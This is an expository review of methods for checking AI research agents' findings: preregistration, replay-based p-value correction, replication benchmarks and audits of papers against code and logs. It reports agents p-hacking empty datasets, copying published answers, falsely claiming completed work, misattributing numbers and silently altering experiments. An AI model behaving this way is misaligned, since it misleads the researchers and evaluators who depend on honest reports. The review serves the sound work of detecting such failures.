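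Defenders reply that preregistration has a narrower purpose. Vaccaro (2026) writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the goal is "not to eliminate flexibility, but to make flexibility visible". A reader who knows that the researchers planned one test and ran one test doesn't have to discount its p-value for unreported tests, and can decide separately whether the test was worth running. Szollosi and colleagues are right that having a plan doesn't show that an idea is good, but this doesn't weaken the case for using preregistration to expose hidden selection.

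Vaccaro's own proposal covers experiments on agents, in which a human researcher studies how language models behave, for example in economic games. Researchers using its template must register the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for handling refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development.

To show why preregistration matters, Vaccaro tested whether models are prone to anchoring, in which an arbitrary first number pulls later estimates towards it. Vaccaro varied the model, prompt, question and other choices to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed no anchoring, more anchoring than people usually show, or the reverse effect.

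John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost used to discourage researchers from trying every version. But a researcher can still run the cheap experiment first and register it afterwards. The template relies on researchers to disclose their trial runs, and Vaccaro concedes that they can lie.

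### When the agent can look first

An agent doing the research can also see results before it registers a plan, because it often starts with a finished dataset. In a new drug trial nobody can do this, because no patient has taken the drug yet. At the prices in the study of opposing beliefs, an agent could try twenty analyses for about $34, register the one that worked, and then follow that plan exactly. A grader who compared the paper with the plan would find nothing wrong, although trying twenty analyses would have made a false positive much more likely.

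People can also do this with existing data, but twenty analyses would take them much longer. However, an evaluator can control an agent far more closely than a journal can control a scientist. The evaluator can withhold the data until the agent has filed its plan, and can record every command the agent runs. This works for a benchmark or a training environment, but not for a journal that receives a paper from someone who ran the agent privately.

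*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard for studies in which a language model produces the data. The safeguard would also work in private. For instance, a researcher might have a model read thousands of food diaries and judge which contain fewer calories. The researcher can push the model's answers towards a desired conclusion by rewording the prompt or changing the settings.

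Under the proposal, the researcher chooses a prompt and settings using current models. They then register the prompt, the settings, the analysis, and a precise rule for which future models qualify, such as general-purpose models from four named companies. When the first qualifying model comes out, they run the registered analysis on it and report the result. The researcher can't tune the prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, and a prompt that misleads one model often doesn't mislead the next.

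Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before the public had capable chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day was lower in calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tested 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. They counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

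| Task | False effects on one model | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The team also followed its own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok. When a simulated cheat always chose the most promising combination, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of false effects. It also preserved real effects. When Thomas and colleagues added a true difference to the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

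The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Of the 184 usable results on the diaries, 24% reached it. If results on one model were unrelated to results on the next, about 76% of the false effects would have disappeared anyway, close to the 73% observed. Many of these effects were probably chance results that any new test would have removed.

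The reviews are a better test of whether misleading prompts carry over. Only 12% of all results in the reviews reached the threshold, so if prompts misled each model independently, about 88% of the false effects should have disappeared. Only 74% did, which means some prompts misled more than one model. About a quarter of false effects survived in each task, so the protocol protects against them much less well than a planned test on new data at a 5% threshold.

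Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not be enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect with at least one combination. A researcher could also cheat by registering many plans in private and revealing only the one that worked. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-identical plans or by making every plan public after a time.

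The median wait for the next qualifying model was only about ten days. But the method helps only when the data are a model's answers. If an agent registers code for a regression on wage records, the code will give the same result whichever model comes out next.

### Replaying the agent

For ordinary datasets, Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that needs no plan. The evaluator restarts the agent on altered data to see whether it would have chosen the same analysis if the result had been less favourable.

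The agent first analyses the full data and reports one analysis, with its code and its p-value, $p$. The evaluator then draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each, which takes very little time. This divides the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most $p$, and unfavourable ones. Next, the evaluator restarts the agent with the original prompt on some subsamples of each kind and counts how often it chooses the same analysis again. If $a_1$ is that share on favourable subsamples and $a_0$ the share on unfavourable ones, then

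$$
p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}.
$$

If there is no real effect, this estimates how often a result at least as favourable would turn up among the datasets on which the agent reports this analysis. When the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, $a_1$ equals $a_0$ and the p-value stays the same.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on data from the economists David Card and Alan Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked the agent, GPT-6-Luna, for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. It reported that the increase had added about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In about 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.043, but this figure is uncertain because the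 number of replays was limited, and its upper bound of 0.052 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

They also tested the correction on datasets where the true answer was known. Some described an invented employment programme. Others came from three published economics studies, with the treatment shuffled or invented so that it could have no effect.

| Data | Agent reported a significant result | Still significant after correction |
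|---|---|---|
| Invented programme, no effect | 98% | 5% |
| Three published studies, no effect | 97% | 6% |
| Invented programme, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 50% |
| Invented programme, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 88% |

The correction brought false positives down to about the intended 5%, but it also missed real effects. A preplanned test of employment would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time. Evaluators should therefore make the agent commit to a good test before it sees the data when they can. Replay is more useful when nobody knew beforehand which outcome to test, or when the agent has already seen all the data.

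The agents' behaviour varied a great deal with the setting. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 openly declined to lead with the most compelling result because it had looked at about 30, and the replays showed no sign of selection. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but it behaved much the same when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. Yet on the invented programme with no effect, it reported a significant finding 74% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported one on all 34 versions of one published trial of a workplace wellness programme.

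Newer models can also show little political bias and still report false positives. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment, in which agents with opposing views on immigration reached opposing results. They found a similar gap between the agents' results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but almost none with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna also found something significant in nearly every empty dataset, so an evaluator who had tested it only for political bias would have trusted it too much.

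Agents' own corrections are a poor substitute for replay. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replay gave 0.053. In 200 runs with the treatment shuffled, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252, so the size of its correction depended heavily on the run. On the invented programme, agents often calculated a corrected p-value in their reports but never submitted it with their main finding.

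Replay also makes demanding assumptions. The agent has to select in much the same way on small subsamples as on the full data, and it has to choose the reported analysis often enough to count. The second assumption may fail when requests are open-ended. In 19 of 99 datasets on the invented programme, no replay chose the original analysis again. The method doesn't yet cover time series or maps, where neighbouring observations depend on one another. It also can't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results, because only the agent can be restarted.

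Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent describes its analysis accurately and judges correctly whether a replay matches it, which they call "trust your agent". When the agent is weak, they suggest having a stronger model review these judgements, as GPT-6.1-Sol did for the restaurant data. If an agent misreports what it did and the reviewer misses it, the corrected p-value will be wrong.

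## Replication as a test of a finding

Preregistration and replay both address how an agent chose its analysis. A replication tests the finding on data that could not have influenced that choice, so it is a valid test even when nobody knows how many analyses the agent tried. A reproduction can't do this because it uses the original data again. If a second team reruns Agent B's best training recipe with the same test set and random seed, they will get the same 2-point gain, whether the recipe works or B was lucky.

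### What a success or a failure shows

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues list three ways to reproduce a result: rerunning the original code, writing new code from the paper's description, and trying other reasonable analyses of the same data, as the many-analyst studies did. The table compares the first two with replication.

| Test | What a success shows | Innocent reasons for a failure |
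|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code on the same data | The code and data produce the reported numbers | Missing files, different software |
| Writing new code from the description | The result does not come from a slip in the original code | A vague description, a mistake by the second team |
| Replicating with new data | The effect also appears outside the first dataset | Bad luck, too small a sample, different conditions |

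How much a replication should change a reader's mind depends on where the finding came from. In the earlier example with 100 true and 1,000 false hypotheses, testing each one ten times produced about 500 positive findings, of which 20% were true. Suppose another team tries to replicate each finding once, with 80% power, and requires a significant effect in the same direction. A false finding passes only 2.5% of the time, so about 80 true findings and 10 false ones will pass. A finding that passes is 89% likely to be true, and one that fails is only 5% likely to be true.

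If the original researchers had tested each hypothesis only once, each finding would have a 62% chance of being true before any replication. A successful replication would raise that chance to 98%, and a failed one would lower it to 25%.

These figures hold only if the two studies don't share a flaw. If both use the same misleading questionnaire, the replication can succeed even if the conclusion is wrong.

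### The human record

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes the best-known replication project in psychology, which repeated 100 studies from three journals with new data. Of the 97 original studies that had found an effect, 35 (36%) showed a significant effect in the same direction when repeated. The replications had an average power of 92%, so about 89 should have succeeded if the original effects had been real and accurately measured. The success rate was about 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology.

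SCORE, a newer programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covers more fields. It drew on papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) describe its replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect in the same direction. About 10% had a significant effect in the opposite direction. If there were no effects, chance would produce that only 2.5% of the time, so some results probably depend on the setting or the population.

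The typical effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, which tend to be overestimates. The replications had a median sample of 545, which is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.25 but would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported.

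SCORE also tested reproduction, which ought to be easier than replication. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers. According to the published version, authors made data available for only 24%. The team rebuilt some other datasets from their original sources and tested 143 papers in all. It reproduced 53.6% of these exactly and 73.5% at least approximately, which for effect sizes meant within 15% of the original.

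In the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, analysts at least approximately reproduced 88% of papers when they had both data and code, 73% when they had only the data, and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset. Each group contained different papers, so access to data and code may not explain the whole difference. An AI research agent can save its data and code automatically, so an evaluator has less reason than a journal to excuse missing files.

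### Why the rate depends on the criterion

A replication rate depends on what counts as a success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Both projects used the three criteria below.

| Criterion for success | Psychology, 2015 | SCORE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 68% | 75% |
| The replication alone is significant in the same direction | 36% | 49% |
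| The original estimate lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 29% |

The last two criteria rank the projects in opposite orders, and sample size is a likely reason. Suppose an original study finds a correlation of 0.40 and the replication finds 0.20. With 68 participants, about the median in the 2015 project, the replication's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.42. It includes zero, so the replication fails the test of significance, but it also includes 0.40, so the replication passes the third test. With 545 participants, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28. It excludes both values, so the replication passes the test of significance and fails the third test.

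Combining the two studies is the most lenient approach because it counts the original evidence again. If an original study of 54 participants found a correlation of 0.40 and a replication with 68 found exactly zero, the combined result would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.045. This approach is unsuitable for an agent that may have searched for its result, because the search would also inflate the combined estimate.

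An evaluator should preregister the criterion for a successful replication and the sample size. A statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original is a reasonable main criterion if the sample is large enough to detect a smaller effect. The evaluator should also report the new effect size, because a real effect may be too small to matter.

### Scoring an agent by independent reruns

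Replication is both a way to score an agent's finding and a practice that scientists consider part of good method. The score depends on whether the effect appears again, so an untidy search doesn't count against an agent whose finding replicates. An agent could also earn points for its method by repeating its own experiment before reporting it and describing it well enough that others can repeat it.

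To score Agent B's training recipe, an evaluator would have B state the claimed gain and submit its code, then run the code on a clean machine. *PaperBenchX* (2026), a UniPat AI benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific papers, works this way. Its evaluator deletes all earlier outputs, restores only the submitted package, cuts off the internet and runs the package again. Only results that this run regenerates can earn points. At this stage the test is only a reproduction, which rules out invented numbers but can't show whether the gain was due to luck.

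The evaluator then replicates the result with new random seeds and fresh test questions. Suppose, as before, that chance variation in each measured gain has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the evaluator runs four independent replications and requires an average gain of at least 1 point, a recipe with no true gain will pass about 0.6% of the time, and one with a true 2-point gain will pass about 99.4% of the time. A recipe with a true 1-point gain will pass only half the time.

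The evaluator also has to count submissions. If B could submit all hundred of its recipes, a worthless one could easily pass by luck, as in B's original search. Scoring the share of submissions that pass would remove this advantage but encourage agents to submit only safe, obvious claims. Tyner and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best replication rate, because exploring unlikely ideas produces many false leads and an occasional large reward. The evaluator therefore needs to combine the replication score with some measure of how much the finding would matter.

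Rerunning an agent is different from retesting its finding. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that produces different proposals in each session. For every published result, its developers deposit the solution and a program that verifies it, so anyone can check the result without running the agent. A new session that found nothing would be evidence that the agent is unreliable, but it wouldn't count against a solution that passes the check.

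### Who would pay

Reproduction is often cheap. In Kohler and colleagues' study, rebuilding a paper's analysis cost an average of $0.93 to $7.54, depending on the agent. Machine-learning experiments cost more. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 conference papers, allows up to 96 hours on a high-end processor per paper, or $192 at its rate of $2 an hour. Expert time can be the larger expense. Each *PaperBenchX* task took about ten hours of doctoral-level work to prepare and validate.

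Some journals already pay for such checks. Among the 62 journals that Miske and colleagues examined, the share that test reproducibility before publication rose from 3.2% in 2018 to 19.4% by mid-2025. Replication with new participants or laboratory samples costs far more, and few journals could pay for it routinely. Developers who profit from their agents' findings could help pay for it through a common fund. But they should not choose who does the replication, because they could keep trying new teams until one confirmed the result.

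A fund could also replicate a random sample of an agent's findings. A sample of 50 would estimate the agent's overall replication rate to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to tell a very reliable agent from a poor one, but it would reveal little about any particular finding outside the sample.

### Where reruns fail

Some findings are impractical or impossible to replicate. An agent might explain why a particular bank failed in 2008, but nobody can rerun the crisis. In the 2015 psychology project, no team took on 47 of the 158 eligible papers, often because they required special equipment or participants who were hard to recruit. Six were judged infeasible, for reasons that included dependence on historical events. Published replication rates therefore mostly describe findings that are practical to repeat.

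Even when a replication is feasible, researchers have to judge what to keep the same. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its political figure. A later team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. If the result changes, the original finding may have been false, or the choice of leader may have mattered.

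A replication that reuses the original code or data repeats any flaw in them. For example, rerunning the code behind The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper would reproduce the overlap between training and test data, even with a new random seed.

A second agent that writes its own code can still make the same mistake as the first. In one of Kohler and colleagues' papers, the text didn't include the dataset's codes for political parties. One agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats, but the correct code was 200. If the original and replicating agents had both made that assumption, they would have agreed on a wrong answer. Using a different model and an independent source of data makes this less likely, but two models may still share a misconception from their training.

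### How well agents reproduce published work

Agents are already good at rerunning working code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Agents receive the data and code without the paper and answer questions about the results, such as the size of a coefficient. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

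The team designed the benchmark to test agents, not the papers. Apart from ten tasks with missing data, they included only results that matched the published ones in three manual runs. Real archives contain more broken code, so agents would probably do worse on them.

Kohler and colleagues set a harder task, in which agents had to write the analysis themselves. They chose 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced, and gave the agents the data, a description of the methods and tables with the numbers removed. Depending on the set-up, 78% to 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and three of the seven set-ups exceeded 85%. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. GPT-5.4 in the open-source program OpenCode scored highest, at 91%, but produced only 81% of the coefficients. If the missing ones count as failures, its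 score falls to about 74%.

The largest source of discrepancies was the papers' descriptions, which were often incomplete or didn't match the code. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers, about half of the individual coefficients also differed significantly between runs, although the overall grades for most tables barely changed. One failed attempt by an agent is therefore weak evidence that a paper is wrong.

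Agents do worse when they have to rebuild whole experiments. In Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark, the highest success rate was 41% on papers released with code, data and trained models, and 27% on those without the trained model. A different agent did best on papers without code, with a rate of 15%. The four agents were not among the strongest available. *PaperBenchX* tested stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on simulations in fields such as chemistry and photonics. The best agent fully reproduced 13 of 93 tasks, although "fully" meant scoring above 90% on a long rubric.

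People have trouble replicating papers too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, which succeeded for 162 of them.

How much a failed replication tells us about a paper depends on these success rates. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of being correct, and an agent can reproduce 15% of correct papers and no incorrect ones. A success would show that the paper is correct, but a failure would lower the chance only to about 46%.

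### Why the replicating agent should not see the result

An agent that knows the published answer may report it without doing the work. SocSci-Repro-Bench can detect this with its ten tasks that lack the necessary data, for which the correct answer is "No Data". Both agents answered all ten correctly in every run when they did not have the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues then gave them the paper. In a further test, they also told the agents to try several defensible analyses and choose results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper".

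| Correct on the ten impossible tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| With the paper | 63% | 90% |
| With the paper and the instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

In the wrong answers, agents often used numbers from the paper to replace what was missing. Access to the paper was enough to lead Claude Code to wrong answers, and the instruction made no clear difference. Codex mostly gave wrong answers after the instruction. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, from three runs of ten tasks, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

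Meanwhile, with the paper and the instruction, scores on the whole benchmark rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. Part of Codex's gain came from giving up less often when code failed to run. But on the other 211 tasks the correct answer is always the published one, so an agent that copied every answer could score 95% without running anything. If a benchmark contains only reproducible results, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether an agent reproduced the results or copied them.

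An agent that knows the original result can bias a replication even without copying it. The agent may keep looking for errors while its own result disagrees and stop as soon as the two match. Each correction may be reasonable, but the final agreement is no longer independent evidence.

Kohler and colleagues hid the results after agents in early trials often copied them. They also checked which files each agent opened and whether its code contained typed-in results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) similarly removes one figure from a paper and has the agent regenerate it. Salunkhe and colleagues let agents read the paper, but an auditor traces every reported number to the run that produced it, and a copied number scores zero. The audit catches copying but is less effective against an agent that runs many real analyses until one matches the paper.

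Hiding the original result keeps the agent from comparing it with its own, which can reveal simple mistakes. Many of the largest discrepancies in Kohler and colleagues' study came from differences in units, such as a paper reporting dollars when the data were in cents. An evaluator can keep this benefit by showing the agent the original after it submits a final answer. The agent can then investigate any difference and submit a correction, and the evaluator can publish both answers.

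## Honest reporting: comparing the paper with the record of the work

A finding can replicate even when the paper misdescribes how the agent reached it. An audit can test that description, without an answer key, by comparing the paper with the agent's code, logs and output files. The audit depends on those files, since Luo and colleagues' auditor did hardly better than guessing when it read only the papers.

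### From the claim to the code and the log

An auditor first splits the paper into separate claims, such as "we trained for 400 epochs" (passes through the training data) or "our method scored 0.87". For each claim, the auditor looks for the code that should do what the paper describes and the log or output file that should contain the result. The auditor records a match if these agree with the paper and a contradiction if they don't. If a file is missing or the code won't run, the auditor records a gap, which means the claim may be true or false.

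Some of these comparisons take little judgement. In an audit of one generated report, *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) looked up every named function in the source files, compared the stated settings with the configuration, and checked the reported scores against the data. It found no substantive mismatch. Looking up a function can show that it exists, but not that it does what the report describes.

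Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, describe an automated auditor called ReAgent. It first reads the code without running it, looking for missing methods, results typed directly into scripts, and test data that leaks into training. It then runs the code, and may repair file paths or software versions but not change the method. In one project, the research agent had reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final stage and recorded the claim as blocked rather than contradicted.

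The test cases came from AutoSOTA, an automated research system that has released 188 projects. Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Among the other 96, human auditors found 28 whose code did not match the paper. The most common problems were core steps of the method that differed from the paper's description (10 cases) and leaked test data (7). Only one project had hard-coded results, and none had an invented dataset.

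Thirty-three projects reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of these had code that did not match the paper. An evaluator who only reran the code would have passed all eight.

ReAgent judged both the code and the rerun correctly for 71% of projects. Going by its published error rates, it caught 23 of the 28 projects with mismatched code but also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. About two in five of its warnings were therefore false. An auditor adapted from Luo and colleagues' work caught all 28, but only because it flagged 94 of the 96 projects.

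### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that applied this kind of audit to new research. Ten scientists, most with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, nearly always their own. The fields included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half of the problems were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise makes a quantum algorithm's output fail. For these, the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

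Each scientist also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. An AI system turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and the computing power the scientists thought adequate. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the evaluators could restart it up to five times to review and improve its work.

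The benchmark has three conditions. Integrity requires work free of fabrication and unverifiable claims. Completeness requires all the files and records the task asked for. Sufficiency requires the paper to meet the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times, and an item passed if at least three of the four judgements were in favour.

No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common fault, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some piece of work. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two presented typed-in results as if the code had computed them.

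Only one paper, written by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed on integrity. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each random seed. None fully met the scientist's standard.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 64 of the traces. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was finished or correct. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completeness check that took its list of runs from the same script, so the check marked all 41 runs as complete even though four planned runs had never been scheduled.

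### How far to trust the verdicts

A paper gets a strict pass only if it passes every item. The integrity rubrics averaged about 18 items per paper, so an agent that passed each item 90% of the time, independently, would get a strict pass on only about 15% of its papers. Item-level pass rates therefore separate the agents better than strict passes do.

| Agent | Papers passing every integrity item (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Integrity items passed | Items on the scientist's task passed |
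|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

Strictness explains only a small part of the failures. If papers needed to pass only 90% of the integrity items, the number passing would rise from 21 to 31, and 104 would still fail. The bottom six agents would still have no passing papers.

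The benchmark did not grade any human papers, so it can't show whether agents report less honestly than scientists do. Some human papers would probably fail too. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used a program called statcheck to recompute roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

Each task description listed the rules of conduct, for instance that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs, so an agent that failed can't be excused on the grounds that it wasn't told. But GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes show only how it reports when it is given such rules, and ordinary users rarely provide them.

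There is also a conflict of interest, because the top-scoring agent and the judge ran on the same model. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as judge because it was more consistent, giving the same overall grade four times running to 86.5% of a sample of papers, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a biased judge can also be consistent. They also asked scientists to criticise agents' papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but none of these papers was by GPT-6 Astra.

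Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubrics. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so both judges failed most of the papers. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those with public weights third, so GPT-6 Astra was not the only judge to view OpenAI's agents favourably. The choice of judge affects the number of passes much more than the ranking.

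### Real numbers in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing papers as not honest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 judgements to find what went wrong. Items that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, items that traced numbers to their source failed 38%, and items on typed-in results failed only 1%. In two typical faults, one paper reported 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

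Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 211 reported results from agents' papers by hand. They found the right source for 158. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as some other quantity, and the remaining 6 did not appear at all. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate, another credited its own method with the baseline's score, and a third gave the result of a single run as an average over three. The researchers conclude that most of the unsupported numbers were real values that the agent had attached to the wrong result.

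The 47-to-6 split is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. To measure how often, Alfaqeeh and colleagues added 7 to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported numbers. About 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. At that rate, if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would still have appeared in the files.

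Numbers that agents invented might match less often than the altered numbers did, because the altered numbers stayed close to genuine results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also report only a few matches with something plainly unrelated, such as a figure of 1.57 for extra quantum gates that matched a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The rarity of such matches favours misattribution over invention, but when files contain many similar results, an invented number can also match a related result by chance. The proportion of wrong numbers that agents invented is still uncertain.

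The re-examination changes the likely explanation for the failures more than it changes the failure rate. Readers still can't rely on the papers, but if agents mostly copy numbers from the wrong place, developers could prevent many of the errors by having a script insert each number from its results file. The script would not prevent false claims of completed work, which appeared in half of the papers.

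### Finding the right source automatically

Because nearly any number appears somewhere in the files, an automated audit has to check the source as well as the value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program for this that uses no language model. For each number in a paper, it finds every entry in the results files that rounds to the same value. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry. If $C$ is the set of words in the paper and $E$ the set of words in the label, the entry's score is

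$$
s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.
$$

The program then repeats the search for ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the number only if its best entry scores at least 0.12 and every decoy scores lower. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the program certified it. In another, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best of them was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the result.

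The table compares three ways of checking the 211 results. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the three best-matching entries for each number.

| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Does the value appear anywhere in the files? | 100% | 94% |
| The program | 49% | 13% |
| A language model | 95% | 36% |

The sample has a larger share of easy cases than the papers do, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the program certifies only about a third of supported numbers overall. In a test on new papers, 19 of the 31 results it did not certify were traceable. The program's failure to certify a number therefore does not show that the record contradicts it.

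When they ran the program on 99 of the papers, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other agents. This supports GPT-6 Astra's lead without relying on a language model's judgement, but the check covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers. The gap probably also overstates the difference in honesty, because the program usually finds a third of supported numbers and could not have certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's unless that agent's files were unusually easy for it to read.

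The language-model judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 well on integrity, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge's rubrics had only two or three items per paper on tracing numbers, so the judge mostly checked headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent reports these correctly but is less careful with the rest. If so, a score based on a few important numbers would be a poor guide to the others.

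### Shrunken experiments and missing parts

Every number an agent reports can be traceable even if the agent ran a different experiment from the one it describes. This is a particular risk when computing power runs short or a download fails. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning methods. Each attempt started from a written contract listing the datasets, essential components, comparisons and expected results.

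The contract is meant to separate harmless repairs from harmful ones. If the processor runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 to 64 pixels on each side, because that changes the experiment.

Thirteen attempts passed every check. Of the other 17, five had lost part of the method or the comparison it needed, and six had changed the training or testing procedure. The remaining six were mainly incomplete. (Ten of the 11 attempts with altered methods or procedures were incomplete too.)

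One agent was supposed to test PEGASUS, a summarising system that depends on extensive earlier training. When the agent couldn't download the trained version, it trained a new one from scratch on 50,000 examples. This version did worse than the systems PEGASUS was supposed to beat, which is weak evidence about the original method. In another attempt, all nine runs on simulated robots crashed, but the agent still claimed success at continuous control, based on a simple pole-balancing task with only discrete actions.

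Yu and colleagues call all of these faults "methodological hallucinations", but the term doesn't fit some of them. In one case, the training was unstable and the expected improvement did not appear, which can happen in an honest reproduction. Two attempts lost marks partly because their output files had non-standard names. The software also categorizes faults by searching for phrases such as "from scratch", so the label "silent" isn't proof that the agent hid the change.

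The descriptions of individual attempts are also sometimes inconsistent. Yu and colleagues write in one place that an agent replaced a text generator with a simple lookup, and in another that the generator answered from memory when its search failed. The study is good evidence that agents take these shortcuts under pressure, but weak evidence of how often they conceal them.
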